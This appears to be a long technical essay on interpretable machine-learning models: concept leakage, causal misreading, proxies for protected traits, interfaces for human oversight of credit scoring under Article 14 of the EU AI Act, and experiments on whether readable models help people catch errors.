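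Checking whether the concepts are accurate won't reveal this. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on artificial pictures of shapes, and both got every concept and every final answer right. When they replaced the concept values with the true ones, one network stayed as accurate as possible, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that accuracy.

They propose measuring leakage directly, with a score called CTL (concepts-task leakage):

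CTL = share of the uncertainty about the answer removed by the predicted concept − share removed by the true concept

If knowing the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the network's value removes 45%, CTL is 0.15. Negative results count as zero. A companion score, ICL, measures extra information that concepts carry about each other. Across eight datasets, CTL correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost when the researchers corrected the concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November, uses CTL to measure leakage.

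A low CTL doesn't prove that the concepts drive the prediction. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a CTL of almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on CTL, which retrains the network with the concept labels shuffled among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so if the network still predicts well, information other than the concepts is passing through the concept layer.

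### Concepts with the wrong name

A concept can also be misnamed. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied concept layers that developers add to a trained network. Developers often lack concept labels for their own pictures, so they take labels from another dataset or generate them with a vision model.

The researchers used artificial pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, with 36 possible classes. In nearly every setup, the network classified almost all the pictures correctly. The researchers then replaced the network's last step with the correct rule for combining colour, shape and texture. If the concepts matched their names, this should have changed nothing.

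| Source of the concept labels | Trained last step | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% |
| The same pictures, with 25% random errors in the labels | 100% | 98% |
| Very different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, a vision model | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 3%. The last step had learned to get the right answer from wrongly named concepts, so its accuracy hid the problem. Random labelling mistakes mostly cancelled out, but consistent ones, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, do not cancel out. The 4% probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary photographs, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, not on shapes against a white background. Steerling's labels also came from another model, so they are worth testing for consistent mistakes too.

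### Remove the leak or control it?

The most direct remedy is to train the concept part separately and round its values to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues treat such networks as free of leakage by construction, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about a picture. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises extra information during training, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each internal value to be predictable from its one concept.

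Blocking leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two networks that identify bird species, each with only 22 named concepts. The one without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, and the one with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should allow leakage but keep the concepts correctable by also training the network to give the right answer after someone has corrected all of them.

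People rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this training on bird data with 50 concepts, correcting them one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average prediction was at some point worse than before any correction. The increases in error were small. An extra training penalty for harmful steps made them about 93% smaller and reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's view that developers can control leakage, but they need to test the few corrections an operator is likely to make.

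### A curve is not a causal effect

An income curve that falls between 40,000 and 60,000 means the model predicts less risk for people who earn more within that range. The curve doesn't show that a raise would make anyone more likely to repay, since people with higher incomes may also have more savings. Similarly, intensive care probably explained the low risk for asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

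An applicant's other features may change with her income. Suppose she gets the raise by moving to a new employer. The income term falls by 0.2, but she now has less than a year in her job, which adds 0.3, so her predicted risk rises. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) makes the general point that changing one input while holding fixed the inputs it influences gives an invalid answer to a "what if" question.

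Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a graph of what causes what and training a readable model for each variable that has causes in the graph. A change in job would then carry through to income, time in the job and finally the risk. The graph makes the assumptions visible, but Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that nobody can fully confirm it is correct. If an expert leaves out an important cause, the answer can be wrong even if every curve is exact. The best test is an experiment, such as offering a lower credit limit to randomly chosen borrowers and seeing who repays.

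### Features that stand in for a protected trait

At a threshold chosen to catch about 85% of past heart attacks, the EBM in the cardiovascular audit detected 89.0% of men's and only 75.4% of women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five splits of the data. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so the gap didn't come from using a readable model.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues then deleted the EBM's graph for sex and every pair term that included it. A gap of 4.3 points remained, which must have come from other features that differ between men and women, such as height. The deletion removed two thirds of the gap, so the paper overstates the role of such proxies in concluding that they account for most of the disparity. Halving the sex terms had already reduced the gap to 4.1 points, so deleting them may even have reversed it, making men's heart attacks harder to detect than women's. The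 paper gives only the size of the gap, not its direction, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Adding a separate constant for each sex after the deletion reduced the gap to 1.0 point. The repaired model treats the two groups more equally because it explicitly uses sex, so a reader who expects a fair model to ignore sex could easily misjudge it as unfair.

### Which test reveals which failure

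An exact display removes only the mismatch between what people see and what the model computes.

| Failure | Does an exact display remove it? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation doesn't match the computation | Yes | Recalculate predictions from the display |
| An input contains the answer | No, but its name may give it away | Check when each value was recorded, then retrain without suspicious inputs |
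| Correlated features share credit arbitrarily | No | Compare equally accurate models, especially on cases where the features differ |
| A concept carries extra information | No | Enter the true concept values and see whether accuracy falls |
| A concept has the wrong name | No | Compare its values with people's labels on the pictures or texts the model will handle |
| A reader takes a correlation for a cause | No | Run an experiment |
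| A feature stands in for a protected trait | No | Compare error rates between groups |

A loan officer can do the first test herself. The remaining tests need training records, the ability to retrain the model, or facts the bank may not hold, such as each applicant's ethnicity. They are mostly work for an administrator or an authority, and even an expert can't do them by looking at the graphs alone.

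## What an interface for examining a model and its results must show

A loan officer has to decide whether to act on a model's result, but she can't retrain the model or run an experiment, so what she can check depends on her screen. For high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to provide "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use.

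### Article 14 as a specification

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't specify what a screen should show (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests measures for each ability in a guide that isn't legally binding. The last column of the table below applies these measures to a bank.

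| Ability | AESIA's measure | On the bank's screens |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Transparency measures, set out in another guide | Error rates by group, and alerts when inputs or refusals shift |
| Resist automation bias | Training and a "forced error" mode | Practice cases with planted mistakes |
| Interpret the output | Detail from the general to the particular, suitable language, counterfactuals | Each factor's contribution in everyday words, and changes that would reverse the result |
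| Override the output | A person who validates decisions, and a log of both the proposal and the final action | "Accept" and "override" side by side, with a field for the reason |
| Stop the system | Immediate deactivation and a continuity plan | A button that sends new applications to manual review |

In forced-error mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. AESIA's example is an insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to flag as wrong and then correct. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could hurt somebody. This restriction is sensible, but people who know they are in a test may be more careful than they are in normal work.

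The override must also work in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. If an officer can accept a refusal with one click but needs a form and a manager's signature to reverse it, she has a strong reason to accept it.

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each high-risk decision before it takes effect, and is wary of relying only on later review because some harm is hard to undo. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that well-organised supervision of a running system may protect people better than merely requiring a human in every decision. The two arrangements catch different mistakes. An officer who checks every refusal can spot a wrongly recorded bill before the applicant loses the loan, but only someone who looks across many decisions will notice that the same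 phone company keeps sending wrong records. A bank therefore needs both, with a different screen for each.

### The operator's view

Take the applicant from the additive-model example, who has missed two payments and earns 40,000. In March, version 7 of the bank's model puts her risk at 33%, and the loan officer sees this:

| Item | Shown to the officer |
|---|---|
| Result | 33% risk of default. The bank refuses at 25%. |
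| Starting point | −1.5 |
| Raises the risk | Two missed payments (+0.9), missed payments at this income (+0.3) |
| Lowers the risk | Income of 40,000 (−0.4) |
| Range | 27% to 40% |
| What would change the result | With one missed payment: 18%, approve |
| Decision | Accept or override, with a reason |

The range comes from the 14 sets of curves that an EBM averages, each of which gives a slightly different risk. All 14 are above 25%, so the refusal doesn't depend on which records happened to be in the training sample. The range can't show whether the facts about this applicant are right, and she says she paid one of the two bills on time.

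*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar screen with child-welfare workers in a Colorado county, who decide in teams which reports of possible abuse to investigate, spending five to ten minutes on each. The county was introducing a model that scores, from 1 to 20, the likelihood that authorities will remove the child from home within two years. When teams tried the score without an explanation, they tended to disregard it if it contradicted their own view.

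Zytek and colleagues built several displays to go with the score, and 13 of the workers used them in 73 case assessments. The workers called the list of factors behind the score helpful in 91.8% of the assessments, a page about past cases with the same score helpful in 20.5%, and a page for changing factors to see how the score responds helpful in 16.4%. They never listed the general ranking of factors as helpful. This supports putting each factor's contribution to the individual case's score at the centre of the operator's screen. However, the cases used synthetic data, and the researchers didn't measure whether the workers made better decisions.

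The model was a linear regression, which many researchers would call interpretable, but the workers still found its list of more than 400 factors confusing. Many factors had almost no weight. The child's age appeared once as a number and again as several yes-or-no lines for age groups, so one group could seem to matter a lot while age itself didn't. The team cut the default list to ten factors, merged the duplicates, and changed "child has siblings: false" to "child does not have siblings". These changes reduce the time people need to understand the program's output, which Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls the "gulf of evaluation".

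Better wording can't fix every confusing explanation. One worker saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the score, and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. The display probably showed the model's behavior accurately, in which case somebody needed to investigate the data.

The workers also objected to seeing similar past cases while deciding, because this could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. County officials thought such cases could help people review unusual scores later. The same risks apply to the loan officer in the earlier example, who compares an applicant named Robert with three past defaulters. A bank could show her how many similar borrowers the model learned from, so she knows how much evidence there is, and reveal their outcomes only after she has recorded her own view.

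In the loan example, the phone company confirms that one payment arrived on time. The officer corrects the record, the risk falls to 18%, and she approves the loan. She picks "wrong late payment" from a short list of reasons. Picking from a list takes less effort than writing an explanation, which matters because oversight can become monotonous, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns. The list also lets someone else count the reasons.

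The applicant needs a simpler screen than the officer's. *GAM Coach* (2023) describes a tool that shows people affected by an additive model what they could do to change its decision.

### The administrator's view

In a normal month, the bank's officers override about 10 refusals. In April they override 34, and for 25 of these they give the reason "wrong late payment". The administrator sorts the 25 by the source of the late-payment record and finds that 22 of the records came from one phone company.

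She can check this against the model. An EBM's total is a sum of contributions, so a change in the average total splits exactly into changes in the average contributions. Suppose the average log-odds of applicants rose by 0.16 since January, with 0.15 from missed payments, 0.03 from the pair term and −0.02 from income. Missed payments then explain nearly all of the rise. She can't tell from this alone whether applicants really paid late more often, but the override reasons suggest that many didn't.

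The phone company sends corrected records, and she uses them to recalculate 180 refusals. Seventy of these applicants now have a risk below 25%, including many who never complained. She could have done this with a black box too, because it only requires rerunning the model. Drift alerts, override counts and version histories also work for any model. A readable model mainly adds an exact account of what has changed.

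She then retrains the model on the corrected data, which produces version 8. Two missed payments now add 1.1 instead of 0.9, because the false records had weakened the link between paying late and defaulting.

Her screen should also show errors by group where the bank has the data, since the model might miss more defaults or refuse more good borrowers in one group than in another. Commercial tools often leave this out. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to examine eight tools that build models automatically. Very few had dashboards that compared groups, and only a few gave visible alerts. Users often couldn't trace the actions they had taken to make a model fairer.

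A user needs to see an additive model's curves to understand the whole model. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) is a tool for such models with three linked displays: the curves, a chart of how the features' contributions add up to one prediction, and a table of the data. For example, a user could compare two houses with predicted prices of $190,606 and $188,620. The quality rating added $22,295 to one prediction and subtracted $14,340 from the other, so the predictions were similar for different reasons.

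Twelve data scientists at a large technology company tried Gamut. Those new to machine learning preferred explanations of single cases, more experienced ones used the curves more, and the most experienced moved between the two. This fits the idea of separate views for operators and administrators, as long as administrators can open any single case from their view. None of the participants was a loan officer, so the study is weak evidence about what loan officers want.

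One participant noticed that many small contributions can add up to a sizeable part of a prediction, which a list of the top ten would hide. Sibyl has a button for showing the rest, and a bank could also add a line with their total so that the officer can still check the sum. Hohman and colleagues also saw participants rush to explain what the tool showed without first asking whether it was correct.

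Hohman and colleagues asked nine machine learning experts what such a tool should do and identified six capabilities, such as explaining one prediction, answering "what if" questions and finding regions where the model is uncertain. None of the six involves overriding a result, stopping the system or keeping a log. Gamut therefore covers the parts of Article 14 about understanding and interpreting, and a bank would have to add the rest.

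### Choosing among a thousand trees

An administrator may also have to choose between many models that are about equally accurate. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for browsing all the good small decision trees for a dataset. It draws them as concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the possible first questions in a tree, the next ring shows the possible second questions, and a segment is larger if more trees use its question. Clicking on a segment zooms in on those trees.

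On the COMPAS data from Florida, the tool displayed 1,365 trees that predict rearrest. All of them used prior crimes, and more than half split on prior crimes first. Only 33 used neither age nor sex. The user can save one of these with a comment explaining why she chose it, which auditors can read later. The comment is valuable because, when 1,365 trees are good enough, the user makes the final choice rather than the algorithm. She would still have to compare the tree's errors between groups, because other features can act as proxies for age and sex.

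Wang and colleagues demonstrated TimberTrek with two invented users and didn't test it with real ones. A similar tool, the dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), works with models from automatic model-building tools. Its grid shows the three most important features in each model, so an administrator can see whether equally accurate models rely on the same information.

### Editing a curve by hand

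*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool for editing an additive model's curves when they look wrong. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, smooth it, make it only rise or only fall, or set it to zero. As they edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the people in the selected range, or for a group such as women.

A doctor used the tool on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The doctor flattened the curve there because the dip might make these children look healthier than they were.

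The team also edited the pneumonia model, which gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. They raised the curve for the oldest patients. Overall accuracy is a poor test of an edit, because it fell by only 0.0004 on 5,000 records even though two more of the 28 patients affected were wrongly classed as likely to die. The tool also showed that women made up a disproportionate share of the 28.

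Seven data scientists then tried GAM Changer on a loan model. The model rated people with almost no debt as less likely to repay than people with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of credit. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one to make it consistent and the other because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". A third wouldn't change it without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out the bumps. All seven used additive models at work and had volunteered through a software package's message board, so a less experienced group might disagree more.

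Their disagreement suggests that a bank shouldn't leave such edits to one person. GAM Changer makes users review every edit before saving, but the same person can make and confirm an edit. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't rule out harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system, and a bank could require the same for each edit.

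The right approver and the right test depend on the reason for the edit:

- **Wrong records.** The bank should correct the data and retrain the model, as it did with the late payments, instead of redrawing the curve.
- **An effect of past treatment**, such as the asthma pattern. Held-out records contain the same distortion, so a repair may well reduce measured accuracy. The approver needs evidence from outside the data, such as medical knowledge or an experiment.
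- **A policy**, such as not penalising people without debts. Someone responsible for lending policy should approve it after seeing what it will probably cost.

To estimate the edit's effect on accuracy, suppose that 400 of 10,000 applicants have almost no debt, and the edit lowers their log-odds of default by 0.3. The bank refuses applicants at −1.1 or higher, so the edit changes a refusal to an approval only for those who were between −1.1 and −0.8 before it. If there are 30, overall accuracy can't change by more than 0.3 percentage points, even if all 30 default. The approver should look at those 30 applications and at how similar borrowers have repaid, and ignore overall accuracy.

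The edit may also have less effect than the editor expects. One of the participants who raised the debt curve pointed out that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would still reflect inexperience with credit. The next time the bank retrains the model, the old curve will come back unless somebody repeats the edit.

GAM Changer saves each edit with a time, an identifier and a message, and one participant said this would help with documentation for auditors. But users can rewrite the messages and discard edits, so the bank also needs a log that nobody can alter. This log should record the old and new values, the reason for the edit, the names of the editor and approver, the test results, and the dates when the edited version was in use.

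Later work offers other ways to control edits. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) lets users change curves while keeping the model within the Rashomon set, so it loses almost no accuracy. This suits edits that are a matter of taste, such as changes to the debt curve, but it could prevent users from repairing the asthma pattern, because that pattern made the model appear more accurate. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* instead proposes training the most accurate EBM and then adding or removing terms on an expert's advice, even if accuracy falls. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), engineers adjust only the curves for features whose physical effects they understand, without retraining the rest.

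*Editable XAI* (2026) describes an editor in which people add, delete and change the rules of a rule-based model. In an early study, 14 people recruited from a university used the editor to write a rule they could understand and agree with while trying to make it more accurate.

### The authority's view

Article 14 is about the people who oversee a system in use, and AESIA's guide doesn't specify a screen for outside inspectors. What inspectors need to see depends on the questions they have to answer. Suppose that in September the loan applicant complains to the financial supervisor that she lost a flat because the bank wrongly refused her loan in March. The supervisor has to establish what the model calculated on the day of the refusal, which facts it used, and what the bank then did.

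The examiner opens the log, which she can read but not change, and replays the decision.

| Model and record | Log-odds | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7, record as it was in March | −0.7 | 33% | Refuse |
| Version 7, corrected record | −1.5 | 18% | Approve |
| Version 8, record as it was in March | −0.5 | 38% | Refuse |

The first row should match the stored result exactly. If it doesn't, the bank has archived the wrong model or data. The second row shows that the false record caused the refusal. The third shows why the examiner can't use the current model, which would give a risk that nobody calculated in March. The bank must also archive the 25% threshold, since a later change to it could reverse the result without any change to the model.

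The log shows when the officer corrected the record and which reason she gave. The examiner can also see that the administrator found 70 similar refusals, and check whether the bank contacted those applicants. The examiner should be able to choose which decisions to replay, because a bank that picks the sample can leave out decisions that would embarrass it.

Finally, she exports the inputs, curves, threshold and log entries. For an EBM, she can then repeat the calculation with a short program of her own instead of trusting the bank's replay button. This doesn't prove that the files are the originals. To address that, the bank could send the supervisor a digital fingerprint of each model version when it comes into use, which is a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anybody alters the file later.

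### Interfaces for language models

Language models have no set of curves to display, so recent interfaces help people search for concepts inside them. Two of them use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features that people can try to name. The names are post-hoc explanations, unlike Steerling's built-in concepts, and need checking.

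*ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for finding a model's features and checking their names. A user searches for a concept, sees which texts activate a feature, strengthens the feature to see how the model's writing changes, and then tests the feature's name on new examples. In one case, a user exploring superheroes found a feature that responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules, so "heroes" would have been the wrong name. The 12 people who evaluated the tool were computer science students with experience of language-model research, so the results are little evidence of how well a loan officer could use it.

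*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which handles a large number of features by arranging them in broad clusters that a user can open step by step, much as TimberTrek does with trees. This might help an administrator find a rare concept she hadn't thought to search for.

Neither tool is designed to replay a disputed decision, and replaying one may be impossible if another company runs the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for hiring systems that include an outside company's language model. They warn that the developer of such a system may not get the technical information needed to show compliance with the AI Act, which also makes oversight harder for the organisation using the system.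 If the outside company withdraws the version that assessed an applicant, the organisation can still show the model's output, but it can't find out what the output would have been if the record had been correct.

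## Do people oversee a model better when they can read it?

A loan officer who can read the bank's points table may predict the model's results better, trust the model more, catch more of its errors, or make better decisions. These outcomes don't always occur together, but researchers often measure one and take it as evidence for the others. In the best-known experiments, people who could see a small model predicted its results much better. But they followed its good advice no more closely, and in most of the tests they corrected a large mistake less.

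### Estimating apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most of them with help from this model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw these weights, and others saw only the price. Two other groups used an eight-feature version, with the weights again either shown or hidden. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, and all participants saw the same eight facts about each one, so any difference between the groups came from the display, not the advice.

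The small visible model was much easier to predict. In the first experiment, a random person who saw it guessed its predicted price more accurately than a random person from the other groups about 73% of the time, judging by the published test statistics. But people who saw all eight weights predicted the model less accurately than people who saw none, and many real models have far more than eight.

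Seeing the small model also made people slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its prices no more closely than people who used the large hidden model. In the second experiment even the difference in confidence disappeared. The third experiment used another measure of trust:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / gap between their first estimate and the model's

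Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the small visible model and the large hidden one. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done better if they had accepted its prices unchanged.

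To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model greatly overvalues it, at about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the model's weights could see the cause of the mistake, but their estimates were still about $37,000 closer to the model's price than those of people who didn't see the weights.

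The table shows this effect for the same apartment in all four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People with a model | How much less people corrected the price when they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to typical American levels | 598 | 0.34 |
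| 3. People gave their own estimates first | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. Even with an effect size of 0.37, if we picked at random one person who saw the weights and one who didn't, the one who saw them would correct the price less only about 60% of the time. The first three experiments found no significant difference for a less unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

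### Why visible weights got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who saw the weights from noticing that the apartment was odd. Another possible explanation was the order of the questions. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's price before giving their own. People who saw the weights could guess the inflated price quite well, and having that number in mind may have raised their own estimates.

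The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the effect remained, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, people corrected the price equally well whether or not they saw the weights. This supports the overload explanation, though nobody measured where participants looked. For a second invented apartment, even stranger than the first, the message reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

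A bank could use these results by flagging unusual applications and asking officers for their own estimate before showing them the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's details until somebody asks for them, but they didn't test this. A flag helps only with oddities that somebody has thought of or that a program can detect.

The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model, because they designed the strange apartments after noticing its large weight on bathrooms. Doctors caught the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data by reading a rule. Both examples suggest that readable models help people who have time to look for weaknesses in advance, but neither was a controlled comparison. The experiments are also limited, because they covered only one simple model and one task, and the participants were members of the public.

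### Graphs, rules and weights

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a model even when it is more accurate than people. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested an additive model, whose graphs show more than a list of weights does. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time. Everyone learned that the model was wrong by about 80 rentals on average, and about half also saw the model's six graphs.

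The graphs did little to reduce participants' reluctance to use the model. Before starting, participants in two of the three groups had to choose whether to use it, and 64% of those who saw the graphs did, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Letting them change each prediction by up to 50 rentals had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

| What participants could do with the model's prediction | Average error, graphs visible | Average error, graphs hidden |
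|---|---|---|
| Accept it as it was | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Change it by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Change it freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| **All participants** | **108.75** | **115.90** |

People who saw the graphs made smaller errors in all three groups, but the overall difference isn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with the graphs lowering the error by up to about 19 rentals or raising it by up to about 4. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. The study is therefore weak evidence that graphs help a little, not evidence that they make no difference. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before making 20 predictions, and the researchers didn't plant any mistakes for them to catch.

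In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested which kind of display helps people predict a model's output. Their 340 participants saw a small decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two. The displays were simplified copies of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, so they were post-hoc explanations, but they looked like readable models.

Neither format was always better. When people could see the display, they correctly predicted the network's answers about mushrooms 79% of the time with the tree and 66% with the weights. When they had to work from memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 64% for both mushrooms and wine, while people who had learned the weights were right 72% of the time for wine. An officer who works from a decision tree should therefore keep it on the screen.

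Participants found it much harder to work out how to reverse a prediction. For wine, they succeeded in 44% of attempts with weights and 27% with a tree. A bank's screen should therefore calculate such changes for the officer and the applicant. Even these results probably overstate how well people can use the displays, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who had failed a simple comprehension check.

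Professionals misread such displays too. In one study, researchers observed 11 data scientists using InterpretML's additive models and SHAP, and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the graphs showed, and many trusted them too much. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misjudged the data and the model despite having such tools. An administrator who has never learned to read an additive model could therefore miss a dangerous curve even when she looks at it.

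Simpler curves may help. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading 144 such plots, and could predict the ratings from the number of peaks and dips. A bank could use this count to find plots that need smoothing or an extra explanation. But people don't necessarily find more errors in plots that take less effort to read.

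### When a display can help at all

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to estimate a display's possible benefit before building it. They note that software calculates an explanation from a case's features and the model's prediction, so someone who already had both and used them perfectly would learn nothing more from the explanation. It can only help people make better use of information they already have.

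This limits how much a display can improve decisions:

largest possible gain = accuracy with perfect use of all the available information − accuracy people already reach

Suppose loan officers who see only the model's score and the application decide correctly in 86% of cases, and perfect use of the same information would raise that to 88%. Showing them the model's reasoning could then add at most two percentage points. The bank might gain more by having officers ask applicants about guarantors or disputed bills.

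Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and did poorly without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information that people weren't already using, and changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

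The perfect decision-maker in this theory also knows how the features relate to the outcome. A real officer may not know that risk rises steeply after a second missed payment, or that the score ignores guarantors. She can learn both from a readable model, so part of the model's value may come from what she learns over many cases, which a one-session experiment would mostly miss.

### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

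*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what trained staff do when a child may be in danger, which experiments with invented apartments can't show. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. For some families, a software fault entered zeros for parts of their history, so the score on the screen differed from the one the model should have given.

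The workers used their own judgment as well as the score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits supported these choices, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families.

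The system marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers still overrode 34% of all these marks and 43% of the mistaken ones.

This is good evidence that staff can limit the harm from a faulty score, but weak evidence about readable models, because the workers saw no reasons for the score. They had the caller's account, county records with the correct history, and experience doing the job before the score existed. They also may not have noticed that a score was wrong. If a caller described a fairly minor problem, a worker might have closed the report whatever the score was.

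De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the features could have helped or hurt oversight. A worker who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family she knew might have discovered the fault. But she might also have seen a neat summary and decided she didn't need to open the original records. The county would have to compare screens with and without the features to find out.

### Green's objection to relying on overseers

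*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, and others require that staff keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the person can override the algorithm, understands it and considers other information.

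Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the machine's output.

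Green argues that requiring oversight can make things worse. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable and that its planned oversight works, and to let the public review this evidence before anyone uses the system.

Green is right that policymakers often assume oversight works without testing it, but part of the argument goes further than the evidence. Green cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as showing that transparency makes people less able to correct errors, but in their experiments this effect disappeared when people made their own estimates first or saw a warning. The hotline workers, whom Green mentions as an exception, also show that the success of oversight depends on the conditions. Green's criticism concerns people who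 judge single results as they arrive. These studies hardly test the different task of an administrator who looks for patterns across thousands of decisions.

### Counting the errors an overseer adds

Suppose a model gives 1,000 results and 50 are wrong. An overseer corrects 20 of the 50 but also overturns 5% of the 950 correct results, which adds about 47 errors. The number of wrong results rises from 50 to about 77. To reduce it, she would have to overturn fewer than 20 correct results, or about 2% of them.

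In general, oversight reduces the number of errors when

share of wrong results corrected × error rate > share of correct results overturned × (1 − error rate)

This gets harder as the model improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 results are wrong and the overseer still corrects 40% of them, she fixes four, so she is useful only if she overturns three or fewer of the 990 correct ones. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of more than a hundred experiments that fits this calculation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than people and raised it where the AI wasn't.

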